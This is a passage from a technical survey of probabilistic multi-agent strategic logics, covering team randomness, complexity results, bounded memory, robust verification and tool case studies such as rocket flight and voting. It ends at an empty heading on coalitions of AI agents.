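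The proof uses value iteration, which for the robots produces 0, 1/4, 5/16, 21/64 and so on, approaching 1/3. Suppose the value of the initial state exceeds t after n rounds. The rank of each state is the first round in which it reached the value it has in round n. In each state, the members always play what was best in the round given by its rank. On average the value never falls from one step to the next, and whenever the play stays at the same value, the rank falls. So, as with the ranks for the forest guards, the play reaches the goal with probability above t.

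An algorithm can now treat the members' probabilities as unknowns, as it did for the forest guards. Brice and colleagues add a discount factor λ as another unknown to exclude false solutions. For the robots and t = 0.3, the conditions are that p and q lie between 0 and 1, 0 < λ < 1, v > 0.3, and

v ≤ λ(pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)v),

v ≤ λ((1 − p)(1 − q) + pqv).

One solution is p = q = 1/2, λ = 0.95 and v = 0.31. The threshold problem is therefore in ∃R.

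### Two suspects in separate rooms

The problem is also NP-hard, which nobody has shown for two-player games. Brice and colleagues prove NP-hardness by reduction from the clique problem, which is to decide whether a graph contains k vertices that are all joined to each other. Their game resembles a police interview in which two suspects in separate rooms claim to know such a clique.

In each round, each team member chooses an index from 1 to k and names a vertex, which they claim is the clique's vertex with that index. At the same time, the opponent chooses an index for each member. If either member's index differs from the one the opponent chose for them, they play another round. Otherwise, the opponent checks that the members named the same vertex if their indices are equal, or two vertices joined by an edge if their indices differ. The team wins if it passes this check and otherwise loses.

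If there is a clique, the two robots can agree in advance on how to number its vertices. Each robot then chooses an index at random and names the vertex with that index. Their indices match the opponent's with probability 1/k² in each round, and they always pass the check, so they win with probability 1.

Now suppose a team can win with probability above 3/4. By the previous result, it can do so with memoryless strategies, which must have the following properties:

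1. Each member uses every index with positive probability, because otherwise the opponent could keep asking for a missing index and the game would never end.
2. For each index, each member has a favourite vertex, named more than half the time when the member chooses that index. Without one, the members would name the same vertex at most half the time when the opponent asks both for that index.
3. The members have the same favourites. If their favourites for some index differed, the opponent could ask both for it, and they would fail with probability above 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4.
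4. The favourites for any two indices are joined by an edge, for the same reason.

The favourites therefore form a clique. So the team can win with probability 1 if the graph has a clique of size k, and with probability at most 3/4 otherwise. Because of this gap, even approximating the team's best winning probability to within 0.1 is NP-hard. The game has only three states and three players, so the difficulty comes from the number of actions.

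With a shared coin, the members could choose both indices together, then name the same vertex if the indices are equal and the two ends of some edge if they are not. They would win with probability 1 on any graph with at least one edge, whether or not it contains a clique.

### Winning with probability 1 or close to it

The clique game also shows that almost-sure reachability is NP-hard for a team of two against one opponent. Luca de Alfaro and Marco Faella had already established in 2003 that the problem is NP-complete. Whether a memoryless strategy wins almost surely depends only on which actions it plays with positive probability. A certificate can therefore list these actions and the states from which the team wins, with a rank for each state. From every listed state, whatever the opponent does, the play must stay within the list and have a positive chance of moving to a lower rank.

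With one player on each side, the problem is in P. If two actions are both safe, a single player can mix them and remain safe, so an algorithm can allow every safe action. This does not work for a team of robots that randomize independently. The robots are safe if they always push left together or always push right together, but if each robot mixes the two, they may push in different directions. The algorithm therefore has to choose between combinations of actions, and there may be exponentially many.

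Sometimes a team cannot win with probability 1 but can win with probability arbitrarily close to 1. In an example from *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness*, two robots try to get through a narrow guarded door. Each robot either crosses or hides, and the guard scans one of them. If both cross, they crash and lose. If exactly one crosses while the guard scans the other, the team wins. Otherwise, they try again.

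If each robot crosses with probability ε, a round ends in success with probability ε(1 − ε) and in a crash with probability ε². The robots therefore succeed overall with probability 1 − ε. For ε = 0.01, that probability is 0.99, and the game lasts 100 rounds on average. The robots cannot guarantee success with probability 1. If both might cross in a round, they risk a crash, and if only one might cross, the guard can scan that one.

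*Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* proves that deciding whether a team can win with probability arbitrarily close to 1 is NP-complete too. The proof replaces exact probabilities with powers of ε. At the guarded door, the probability of success is of order ε and the probability of a crash is of order ε², so success almost always comes first when ε is small. A certificate consists of an exponent for each action and one response by the opponent. The exponents may be exponentially large, but they have only polynomially many digits. An algorithm can check in polynomial time that no other response does more damage.

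### Memory against an opponent without memory

Memoryless strategies are enough for the team only because the opponent may use memory. Brice and colleagues found a game where the team needs memory to do its best against a memoryless opponent.

The opponent and both team members choose *a* or *b*, and the team wins if all three choices agree. One member can also choose to wait, which shows everyone what the opponent has just chosen and starts the round again. Without memory, the team can guarantee a winning probability of only 1/4, by each member tossing a fair coin. If the members have memory, one can wait once and then both can copy the choice they saw. If the opponent chooses *a* with probability w each time, the team then wins with probability w² + (1 − w)², which is at least 1/2.

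The team can use the opponent's earlier choice as a shared coin flip. An opponent with memory would know the result and choose the other action. So in logics where all agents are memoryless, such as the decidable version of Probabilistic Strategy Logic, a negative answer may not hold for a coalition with memory.

### A logic for both kinds of randomness

To remove the ambiguity, Brice and colleagues introduce Individually Randomised ATL (IRATL). Each strategic operator carries two labels. One is *sh* if the members share a source of randomness and *ind* if they randomise individually. The other gives the required guarantee, which can be *sure* (on every play), *almost* (with probability 1), *limit* (with probability as close to 1 as desired), >t or ≥t. For the robots at the sliding door,

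⟨⟨R2D2, C3PO⟩⟩ˢʰ_almost F through and ⟨⟨R2D2, C3PO⟩⟩ⁱⁿᵈ_>0.3 F through

are both true, but the first becomes false if *ind* replaces *sh*.

Model checking is in PSPACE for formulas that do not combine *ind* with the guarantees *limit*, ≥t, or, for an "always" goal, >t. If the size of the game is fixed, it takes polynomial time. Goals of the form "always p, with probability 1" are easy because randomising does not help. If a strategy is safe, then in each state the members can pick one joint action it might produce and always play that.

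Thresholds below 1 are harder for such goals. Even in two-player games, a player may need infinite memory to keep a positive chance of staying safe forever. With two players, an algorithm can avoid this difficulty by determining what the opponent can force instead, but this method relies on the max-min and min-max values being equal.

The follow-up paper settles the case of *limit*. For "always" goals, *sure*, *almost* and *limit* are equivalent. Model checking IRATL without numerical thresholds is Δ₂ᴾ-complete, even for teams of two in games without chance. This is the same complexity class as for the hiring committee, although here everyone sees the whole state.

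The problem remains open for thresholds of the form ≥t, and for >t with "always" goals, when members randomise individually and may use memory. If the members must be memoryless, the inequalities from the previous section show that both cases are in ∃R.

### How large a game can a computer solve?

Brice and colleagues tested their algorithms on three families of games, limiting each run to 600 seconds on an ordinary computer with 16 GB of memory. In the first family, team members try to meet at one point of a graph before a pursuer catches any of them. In the second, robots cross a grid without colliding while the opponent controls the wind. In the third, sensors send packets over radio channels that the opponent can jam.

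Translating the whole game into one formula about real numbers failed on all 16 games with individual randomness, including one with only five states. Value iteration did better because it solves a small problem for one state at a time. With an exact solver for these small problems, it finished 6 of the 16 games. The results include:

| Game | States | Individual randomness | Shared randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
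| Meeting, first graph | 27 | 0.290 | 0.500 |
| Meeting, fourth graph | 125 | 0.348 | 0.999 |
| Grid with wind | 16 | 0.293 | 0.324 |
| Radio, two channels | 5 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The effect of using separate coins varies widely. In the fourth graph, it reduces the team's chance of success by almost two-thirds, while the sensors' chance stays the same.

A faster version uses a numerical optimiser, which may return a strategy that is only locally the best. It finished all 16 games within 11 seconds, including one with 1,296 states and 38,416 transitions. A team can actually play the strategies it finds, so apart from rounding, its results never overstate what the team can guarantee, but they can be too low. On the grid in the table it found 0.274 instead of 0.293. On the largest grid it found 0.004, and the only available upper limit is 0.011, the value with shared randomness. There is also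 no certified rule for when to stop. Even for two players, value iteration may need a doubly exponential number of rounds to get close to the true value.

For almost-sure reachability, Brice and colleagues translated seven meeting games into satisfiability problems. The largest had 1,728 states and 97,336 transitions, and the solver took 94 seconds with individual randomness and 58 seconds with shared randomness. PRISM-games, an established program that assumes shared randomness, took 42 seconds. They write that solving times grow much faster with individual randomness, but the evidence for this is weak, since one of the larger games took less time with individual randomness (5 seconds) than with shared randomness (8 seconds). In each game, the answer was the same for both kinds of randomness, so none of the seven is like the sliding door, where a team needs a shared coin to win with probability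 1.

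## Limited memory and uncertain probabilities

Most real agents can remember something, but not everything. Berthon and colleagues give each member of a coalition b memory states, for a fixed number b. A strategy is then a finite automaton with three parts:

- *start* gives the agent's first memory state, based on its first observation;
- *act* gives an action for each memory state and observation;
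- Δ gives the next memory state for each memory state and observation.

An agent with b = 1 is memoryless. Each part may be deterministic or randomised.

Logicians more often define limited memory as recalling the last k observations. To show that automata can do more, Berthon and colleagues use an example that amounts to the following game. A light flashes blue or red with probability 1/2 each. The agent then waits in a room, which it leaves with probability 1/2 at each step, and must go through the door that matches the light. An agent with two memory states, one for each colour, can win with probability 1.

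An agent that recalls its last k observations, including the current one, has forgotten the colour if it waited for more than k − 2 steps. It must then guess, so its overall probability of winning is 1 − 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, which is below 1 for every k. If the agent leaves the room with probability 1/100 at each step and recalls ten observations, it wins with probability about 0.54.

Conversely, an automaton can imitate an agent that recalls k observations, but it may need far more than k memory states. Suppose the light has three colours and the agent must name each colour one step after seeing it. Recalling two observations is enough, but an automaton with two memory states cannot keep track of three colours. With n possible observations, an automaton may need about nᵏ⁻¹ memory states.

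### Memory as part of the state

Fixing the number of memory states, b, turns the problem into one about memoryless agents in a larger model. Each state of the new model consists of a state q of the old one and a memory state for every coalition member. At each step, a member chooses both an action and its next memory state. It sees its own memory state and whatever it could see of q in the old model. A memoryless strategy in the new model is a strategy with b memory states in the old one.

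In the two-door example with repeated attempts, a deterministic agent with two memory states can follow the rule "in state 1, open left and move to state 2; in state 2, open right and move to state 1". This rule is memoryless in the enlarged model, and an agent following it wins by the second attempt.

If each of the c coalition members has b memory states, the number of states grows by a factor of bᶜ. An agent with k observations and m actions has mᵏ deterministic rules without memory and (mb)ᵏᵇ with it, not counting the choice of the first memory state. A voter with two observations and two actions therefore has 4 rules without memory, 256 with two memory states and 46,656 with three.

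Berthon and colleagues state that their complexity bounds are the same for agents with bounded memory as for memoryless agents. This clearly holds if the size of the coalition is fixed, because adding the memory states then enlarges the model only polynomially. But ten members with two memory states each make the model 1,024 times as large, and Berthon and colleagues do not discuss this factor in their proofs.

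Randomised memory causes a different problem. If a member updates its memory by tossing a coin, the opponents cannot see the result. The member could run the lamp automaton from the earlier section in its own memory, with an opponent pressing the buttons. Checking even a given strategy would then mean solving the undecidable problem of the blind agent. The bounds for randomised strategies therefore seem to require that members randomise only their actions, or that opponents can see their memory. (The definition also limits opponents to their own observations, which would again make the problem undecidable, but the proofs let them see the whole state.)

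A coalition that cannot force a goal with b memory states may be able to force it with b + 1. One of the agents in an earlier example needed 30,030 memory states.

### Strategies as short lists of rules

Even an automaton with few states can be hard for a person to follow. Wojciech Jamroga, Vadim Malvone and Aniello Murano therefore introduced natural strategies, which are ordered lists of rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". The agent uses the first rule whose condition holds and whose action is available. The last rule is a default that always applies.

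Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the idea to systems with chance. One of their examples is a voter using an electronic voting system:

1. If you have a ballot and have not scanned it, scan it.
2. If you have scanned it and have not voted, enter your vote.
3. If you have entered your vote but not checked its signature, check the signature.
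4. If the check failed, cancel the vote.
5. If the check succeeded, confirm the vote.
6. If you have voted and have a readable receipt, shred it.
7. Otherwise, do nothing.

The second condition still holds after the voter has entered a vote, so the list works only if "enter your vote" is then no longer available.

The size of a strategy is the number of symbols in its conditions, not counting parentheses. With one signature and one receipt, this list has size 36. The logic NatPATL adds a size limit k to PATL's strategic operator, so that

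⟨⟨voter⟩⟩≥0.9, k F signature-checked

means that the voter has a strategy of size at most k that gets the signature checked with probability at least 0.9. For this goal, rules 1, 2, 3 and 7 are enough, with a total size of 18. A negated formula can state that the voter has no simple way of keeping a receipt as proof of how they voted. This does not rule out a more complicated way.

Conditions may also use regular expressions to refer to the past. In the game with the blue and red lights, the list "if the light was ever blue, take the blue door; otherwise, take the red door" has size 9. Such a list can be much shorter than the equivalent automaton. The condition "the light was blue exactly 20 steps ago" takes about 40 symbols to write, but an automaton must store the last 20 observations, which requires more than a million memory states.

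The 2024 paper gives these bounds for model checking:

| | Deterministic rules | Randomised rules |
|---|---|---|
| NatPATL | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | in EXPSPACE |
| NatPATL* | in 2NEXPTIME, 2EXPTIME-hard | in 3EXPSPACE |

(2NEXPTIME contains the problems whose yes answers have certificates that one can check in doubly exponential time, and 3EXPSPACE allows triply exponential memory.)

Berthon and colleagues first published the top-left entry as NP-complete, then corrected it after Jamroga spotted a mistake. The NP bound holds only for formulas without negation, because a formula may also state that no strategy exists. The corrected paper still proves only NP-hardness, although Δ₂ᴾ-hardness is already known for natural strategies without memory in systems without chance.

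The Δ₂ᴾ upper bound is convincing for rules about the present. For rules about the past, the proof assumes that a given list of rules can be checked in polynomial time, but this check can be PSPACE-hard. For example, if an opponent produces a sequence of letters and the agent wins when the sequence matches the regular expression in its first rule, checking that the agent always wins means checking that the expression matches every sequence, which is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can still try every list and solve the resulting MDPs in exponential time.

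The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete for NatPATL*. The added difficulty comes from checking a goal of linear temporal logic after guessing the rules. An algorithm can try every list of rules instead of guessing and still finish in doubly exponential time.

With randomised rules, the probabilities again become unknowns in a sentence about real numbers. Berthon and colleagues use a separate unknown for each state of the automata that track the conditions. There may be exponentially many of these states, which gives the EXPSPACE bound. For NatPATL*, the sentence must also contain a deterministic automaton for the goal, which can be doubly exponential in size, and deciding whether the sentence is true adds a third exponential.

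The methods for the forest guards lower some of these bounds. If the rules refer only to the present, an algorithm can guess the conditions and needs only one unknown per rule and action. This puts NatPATL in PSPACE. For NatPATL*, doubly exponential space is enough.

### Probabilities that are only estimates

Every model so far has had exact probabilities. In practice, people often estimate them from data, and different weather centres may give different chances of rain for the same place and day. A strategy is robust if it works in every model whose probabilities are within a given margin of error of the estimates.

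The simplest kind of error lets each transition probability differ from its estimate by up to ε, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. Recall the river, where normal quality becomes high or low with probability 1/2 each if only one company treats its wastewater. In the exact model, company 1 can treat its water and ensure that the quality is high at the next step with probability 1/2, so

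⟨⟨1⟩⟩≥1/2 X high

is true when the quality is normal. Berthon and colleagues show that this ability disappears for ε = 0.05. The true probabilities may be 0.45 for high and 0.55 for low, and company 1 can then guarantee only 0.45. Any error above 0 has the same effect on this formula, because the threshold equals the exact value.

Other abilities are either much more robust or much more fragile. The following table gives the probabilities that the companies can guarantee from normal quality:

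| Goal | Exact model | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.05, no new transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1: high at the next step | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Company 1: high eventually | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both: high at the next step | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Both: never low | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For every ε below 1/4, Company 1 can still force high quality eventually, because it keeps getting new chances. At ε = 1/4, the river may stay low forever once it becomes low.

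The last row changes the most. Even if both companies always treat their water, an error of 0.05 allows the river to go straight from high quality to low, which was not possible before. The river then has only a 0.6% chance of avoiding low quality for a hundred steps, and no chance of avoiding it forever. With an error of 0.0001, reaching low quality may take 10,000 steps on average, but the probability of avoiding it forever is still 0.

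In *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, He and Parker (2026) exclude new transitions by requiring each probability to be either exactly 0 or in an interval whose lower end is above 0. This is reasonable if the modeller knows which events are possible but not how likely they are. The agents see the whole state, and an extra player, nature, chooses the unknown probabilities and sides with the opponents. The robust game then becomes an ordinary game between two players.

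### Errors that move together

Errors may also depend on each other. Parametric models, like the parametric Markov chains mentioned earlier, can express this because the same unknown parameter may occur in several transition probabilities. In the river example by Berthon and colleagues, a parameter x lies between 0 and 0.25. When only one company treats its water, normal quality becomes high with probability 0.5 + x, but high quality stays high with probability 0.75 − x.

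Suppose the quality is normal, company 1 always treats and company 2 always discharges. The probability that the quality is high both one and two steps later is

(0.5 + x)(0.75 − x).

This is 0.375 at x = 0 and at x = 0.25, and slightly higher in between. It is also the probability that the quality is high after exactly two steps. If the two errors were independent, company 1 could guarantee only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

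Berthon and colleagues distinguish models with a fixed number of parameters, where only a few critical components are uncertain, from models where the number of parameters can grow with the model.

### One strategy for all models

"The coalition can force the goal despite errors" can mean either that each possible model has a winning strategy, or that one strategy wins in all of them. Suppose a prize is behind the left of two doors with probability x, where x is between 0.4 and 0.6, and behind the right door otherwise. An agent must open one door without randomising. For every x, one of the doors wins with probability at least 1/2, but an agent that does not know x can guarantee a winning probability of only 0.4, whichever door it opens.

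The formal definition by Berthon and colleagues has the first meaning, but their proofs use the second, which fits their aim of finding robust strategies. He and Parker point out a similar difference for Nash equilibria, since every possible model may have an equilibrium even if no single combination of strategies is an equilibrium in all of them.

The difference matters most for formulas with a negation. One of the security properties in the 2026 paper is that an attacker has no strategy for gaining unauthorised access with probability at least 0.2. Suppose the attacker's only useful strategy succeeds with probability between 0.15 and 0.35, depending on the model. Because this probability falls below 0.2 in some models, the attacker has no robust strategy under the second meaning, and the negated formula is true, even though the real attacker may succeed with probability 0.35. Greater uncertainty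 would make the system easier to certify as secure. To limit what an attacker can do, the semantics must instead let nature choose the probabilities that most favour the attacker.

### How hard robustness is to check

The 2026 paper gives these upper bounds:

| Kind of error | Reachability, whatever the agents do | PATL with b memory states |
|---|---|---|
| Each probability off by at most ε | P | Σ₂ᴾ |
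| Fixed number of parameters | NP ∩ coNP | Σ₂ᴾ |
| Any number of parameters | ∀R | Σ₃ᴿ |

Σ₂ᴾ is NP with an NP oracle, and it contains Δ₂ᴾ. ∀R is the counterpart of ∃R for sentences that begin with ∀, and Σ₃ᴿ covers sentences about real numbers of the form ∃∀∃. The middle column is for agents who see the whole state. In the last column, the coalition's strategies are deterministic in the first two rows and may be randomised in the third.

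For errors of at most ε, the algorithm guesses the coalition's strategy and then computes the worst outcome that nature and the opponents can jointly cause. This computation takes polynomial time, so checking a formula with one strategic operator is in NP. For nested formulas, the algorithm guesses which inner formulas are true and confirms the guess with an NP oracle.

This second guess is also unnecessary. As with the hiring committee, an algorithm can work from the innermost formula outward, asking the oracle about each inner formula in turn. The problem is therefore in Δ₂ᴾ. It is also Δ₂ᴾ-hard, because setting ε = 0 and b = 1 gives the memoryless problem with exact probabilities.

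For agents with more than one memory state, the polynomial-time check is too pessimistic if the errors in the probabilities are constant. The enlarged model contains several copies of each original state, and the check allows a different error in each copy. Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent needs heads followed by tails. If the error is constant, the agent succeeds with probability at least 0.24. If the error can change between tosses, that probability may be only 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.16. A positive answer is still reliable, but a negative one may be wrong unless the probabilities can change over time.

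With a fixed number of parameters, a "no" answer has a short certificate, which is a strategy for the opponents that succeeds for some values of the parameters. The argument for "yes" certificates is less convincing. It relies on guessing a single worst response by the opponents and checking that it is the worst for all parameter values. But if one response does damage with probability x and another with probability 1 − x, the worst response changes at x = 1/2. Without this part of the proof, PATL with a fixed number of parameters is only known to be one level higher, in Δ₃ᴾ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with an oracle for Σ₂ᴾ.

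Berthon and colleagues leave the lower bounds open. They tried to prove Σ₂ᴾ-hardness for errors of at most ε by encoding statements of the form "there are values for the variables X such that, for all values of Y, the formula B is true". One agent sets X and its opponent sets Y. The construction fails because the opponent sees the whole state and can give the same variable different values in different parts of the formula. Such attempts are unlikely to succeed because, given the Δ₂ᴾ upper bound, a proof of Σ₂ᴾ-hardness would make the two classes equal.

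They describe even the hardness of reachability with any number of parameters as an open problem, but this seems to be true only for some thresholds. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) gives the ∃R-completeness result used for the forest guards, which covers thresholds of the form "at least d". The negated question, whether the probability of reaching the target is below d for all parameter values, is therefore ∀R-complete. For the full logic, a wide gap remains between ∃R-hardness, which already holds when the probabilities are exact, and the upper bound Σ₃ᴿ.

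## What existing software has checked

The main verification programs each cover part of the problem of checking PATL formulas for agents who see only part of the state. PRISM-games handles chance and simultaneous moves, but it assumes that everyone sees the whole state and treats a coalition as one player, so the members share their observations and randomness. An extension by He and Parker allows uncertain probabilities, and they found that, for two players with opposed goals, checking takes about as long as it does with exact probabilities.

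MCMAS handles agents with imperfect information, but mainly answers yes-or-no questions about systems without chance. *ATL*AS* (2025) presents a tool for ATL* that also gives yes-or-no answers and outperforms an extension of MCMAS. Storm can calculate probabilities for a single agent in a POMDP. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) explains that the exact problem is undecidable for an agent with memory, so algorithms either look for good strategies or prove bounds on the best probability. STV searches for memoryless strategies under imperfect information, and its developers have recently added support for probabilities.

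### A rocket that can switch off its engine

*Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* applies STV to Perun, an 11.5-metre rocket that the Polish company SpaceForest is developing to carry experiments to an altitude of 150 km. The rocket is the only agent, and at each step it either keeps its engine running or disengages it. A state records the time, position, velocity and orientation, and is good if it is close enough to the planned flight. The transition probabilities are frequencies from test flights and a simulator.

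The study checks three formulas, each for d = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9:

- ⟨⟨rocket⟩⟩≥d F (good ∧ finished)
- ⟨⟨rocket⟩⟩≥d G (disengaged → good)
- ⟨⟨rocket⟩⟩≥d G (finished → good ∨ disengaged)

In one version of the model the rocket sees its exact state, and in another its sensors round everything to whole numbers. A third version has full observation and no probabilities. These are the running times for the first formula, with d = 0.25 where there are probabilities:

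| Time step | States | No probabilities | Exact sensors | Rounded sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1,102 | 0.008 s | 4.5 s | 6.5 s |
| 0.5 s | 2,209 | 0.02 s | 60 s | 80 s |
| 0.2 s | 5,602 | 0.09 s | 17 min | 30 min |
| 0.1 s | 11,210 | 0.12 s | over 4 hours | over 4 hours |

Whenever STV finished, the formula was true for d = 0.25 and false for d = 0.9. The third formula was much faster to check, taking at most 44 seconds even on the largest models.

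The timeouts with exact sensors probably come from STV's method, not the problem. A single agent that sees the whole state faces an MDP. The state includes the time, so no state can recur during the flight, and one backward pass through the model would give the best probability for every state. That should take well under a second for 11,210 states. Rounded sensors make the problem harder in general, but here they increased the running time by less than a factor of two.

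Some of the answers are also hard to interpret. Without probabilities, the first formula was true at every time step. If this meant that the rocket could succeed on every possible flight, it would also succeed with probability 1 once probabilities were added, yet the formula was then false for d = 0.9. Without probabilities, the rocket itself probably picks the next state from the possible ones, so the positive answer would show only that some successful flight exists.

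With exact sensors and d = 0.5, the second formula was true for steps of 1 s, false for 0.5 s, true for 0.2 s and false for 0.1 s. Shorter steps spread the same flights over more states, so each estimated probability is based on fewer observations. If the threshold is close to the true value, the result could easily flip back and forth, a problem that robust strategies are meant to address.

The third formula was true even for d = 0.9 with exact sensors, but it is a weak safety guarantee because every flight that ends with the engine disengaged counts as a success, wherever the rocket lands.

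### Voting before a deadline

Jamroga, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Timed ATL*, add continuous time to PATL. In their logic, PTATL, the formula

⟨⟨voter⟩⟩≥0.8 F[0,8] voted

means that the voter has a strategy for casting the intended vote within 8 time units with probability at least 0.8. The voter can choose between three ways of voting:

| | Post | Internet | Polling station |
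|---|---|---|---|
| Voting period | 1 to 7 | 6 to 9 | 10 to 11 |
| Probability of avoiding coercion | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.99 |

The polling station is the safest but opens too late, so the voter should vote by post.

Clocks can take infinitely many values, so the standard method groups these values into finitely many regions within which the same formulas are true. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of clocks. For memoryless agents with imperfect information, PTATL model checking is PSPACE-hard, and it is in EXPTIME for deterministic strategies and in 2EXPTIME for randomised ones. The lower bound holds even for an empty coalition, because checking a timed system without any strategies is already PSPACE-hard.

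No existing tool supports the whole logic, so Jamroga, Kwiatkowska and colleagues combine two. IMITATOR analyses real-time systems with unknown parameters but without probabilities. PRISM calculates probabilities but cannot search for strategies under hidden information. The combination works as follows:

1. Remove the probabilities and turn each of the voter's choices into a parameter.
2. Use IMITATOR to list the strategies that can meet the deadline.
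3. Fix each of these strategies in turn and use PRISM to calculate its probability of success, stopping when one reaches the threshold.

In the example, IMITATOR finds two strategies, voting by post and voting online. PRISM gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6.

With one voter, the whole procedure takes between one and two seconds. With four voters and five candidates, it takes 8,107 seconds, or two and a quarter hours. With five voters and three candidates, it runs out of memory at 32 GB.

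The third step is wrong because it uses PRISM to compute the maximum probability over everything the other agents might do, while PTATL requires the minimum. In the hiring committee, the maximum would give voter 1 a probability of 1 of getting Ben hired, because voter 2 might vote the same way, but the correct answer is 0.24. The procedure is therefore not sound in general, although the paper claims it is.

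The difference seems to matter even in the election. A PTATL strategy determines what the voter does but not when, and the published model doesn't require the voter to post the ballot in time, so the guaranteed probability is 0 under the worst possible delay. Correcting this would require both computing the minimum probability and changing the model so that the voter must act before the deadline.

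### Checking the parts separately

Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids searching the whole system for strategies by checking each part against a simplified description of its surroundings. Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Mikulski (2025), in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Abilities in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems*, develop several such rules for PATL*. One of them proves ⟨⟨C⟩⟩≥d ψ in three steps:

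1. For each member i, choose an assumption Aᵢ about how its neighbours behave and a subgoal ψᵢ. Find a strategy with which i achieves ψᵢ on every play that fits Aᵢ.
2. Check that the neighbours really do behave as Aᵢ describes.
3. Fix all these strategies in the full system, and check that ψ has probability at least d whatever the other agents do.

The rule is sound because step 3 tests the strategies against every possible response. Any combination that passes therefore proves ability, however it was found. Steps 1 and 2 only help to find promising strategies without trying every combination. Step 3 still needs a model of the full system, but checking fixed strategies is much easier than searching for them.

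The subgoals must hold on every play, not just with high probability. To explain why, Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Mikulski describe a game in which two agents can each force their own subgoal with probability 0.9, but no play achieves both. Such a game is impossible under PATL's definitions, because each agent's guarantee holds whatever the other does. If both follow their strategies, each subgoal fails with probability at most 0.1, so both succeed with probability at least 0.8.

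In general, if m members can force their subgoals with probabilities d₁, …, dₘ, together they can force all of them with probability at least

d₁ + … + dₘ − (m − 1).

This rule is sound without step 3, but it becomes useless when the probabilities are low. For example, if p₁ is true when a coin lands heads and p₂ is true when it lands tails, each has probability 1/2, but they are never both true.

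The 2025 paper has no experiments, so it does not show how much time the probabilistic rules save. *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2023) reports measurements for an earlier version without chance. In its experiments, robots in a factory must keep their batteries from running out until at least one of them delivers a package. The experimenters guessed that the first robot could deliver a package alone, so the others only had to preserve their energy.

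For the smallest factory with two robots, splitting the problem cut the number of states from 8,170 to 1,356. With three robots, it cut them from about 550,000 to 27,000, and a search that had timed out finished in under 0.01 seconds. With four robots, the search timed out even after the split. In a second experiment, where robots worked in pairs, checking six robots took 0.36 seconds after the split, while the full model ran out of memory with four.

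The simplest rule can fail even when the coalition can achieve its goal. Two trains that share a tunnel can take turns so that each passes through it infinitely often, but neither can guarantee this alone, because the other might stay in the tunnel forever. The trains must then be checked as a pair, which saves no work if they are the whole coalition.

These rules also apply to partners with perfect recall, for whom model checking is undecidable. In the version without chance, the simplest rule replaces model checking with several one-agent problems, which are decidable. The rule cannot find every winning strategy, so this is consistent with the undecidability theorem.

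### What a shortcut can prove

Programs use several shortcuts when an exact answer would take too long. They differ in what their answers prove:

| Method | Does a yes prove ability? | Does a no prove inability? |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every deterministic memoryless strategy | yes | yes, for agents limited to such strategies |
| Lower approximation | yes | no |
| Upper approximation | no | yes |
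| Heuristic search with an exact check | yes | no |
| Heuristic search with simulated opponents only | no | no |

An upper approximation gives the coalition more power than it has, for example by letting its members see the whole state and share their randomness. PRISM-games can therefore prove that a coalition with imperfect information cannot force an outcome, by showing that it could not do so even with this extra power.

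A lower approximation makes the task harder than it really is. A simple one works backwards from the goal like the ATL algorithm, but it must add states that look alike together, and only if the same action works in all of them. In the two-door example, the upper approximation gives yes and the lower one gives no, so they don't determine the answer.

STV offers approximations of this backward kind. *STV+Reductions* (2023) describes them along with methods for shrinking the model before the check, and *STV+AGR* (2022) adds assume-guarantee reasoning. Mikulski and colleagues report that approximation works rather well for single agents but poorly for coalitions. One reason may be chains of look-alike states, as in the tape game. A simple lower approximation has to treat a whole chain as one group, and few actions work in every state of a long chain. In the robot experiment, approximation was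 inconclusive for two robots in the full model, but gave a definite yes for three when the program checked them separately.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for heuristic search. Qwen3-32B, a small open-weight model, is given a game without chance and proposes short lists of rules, like those for the voter in the previous section. A model checker tests each proposal. If the search fails, the program checks whether the coalition could win with unrestricted ATL strategies. This check is an upper approximation, so if the coalition fails it, that proves no list of rules would work.

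On 1,411 test games, the program's answers counted as correct in 92% of cases. In 41 games the proposed strategy failed the check, and in 72 the language model found no strategy although an unrestricted one existed. Some of those 72 may not be errors, because a sufficiently short list of rules may not exist, but the program cannot determine which.

Aruta and colleagues compare their program, which uses a language model, with a tool that searches through all the short lists. The search tool took about 312 seconds on a game with 12 states and timed out at 14, while their program handled 50 states and a coalition of 11 agents in about 200 seconds. The comparison overstates the language model's advantage, because an exhaustive search can also prove that no short list works.

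### States or strategies?

The number of strategies is the main limit on searching for short lists of rules. The known bound on the number of lists of size at most k has k² in an exponent, so even a tiny game can have too many to search.

In the election, IMITATOR left only two strategies to test, but each additional voter multiplied the number of states until memory ran out. With three robots, the search for a strategy timed out, and with four, the model was too large for memory.

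The worst-case bounds don't show this growth because they are functions of the size of a model that already lists every state. If each of n agents can be in ten local states, the system may have 10ⁿ states, so an algorithm that takes polynomial time in the number of states can take exponential time in the number of agents.

With only one agent, checking can be fast even when the number of strategies is enormous. In the smallest rocket model with exact sensors, two actions in each of 1,102 states would allow about 10³³¹ deterministic strategies, yet STV took 4.5 seconds. Its running time grew roughly as the third or fourth power of the number of states.

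Randomised strategies for coalitions with imperfect information remain largely untested. The PTATL program cannot search for them, and the assume-guarantee rules exclude them. The solver for teams whose members randomise independently requires every member to see the whole state.

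## Coalitions of AI agents

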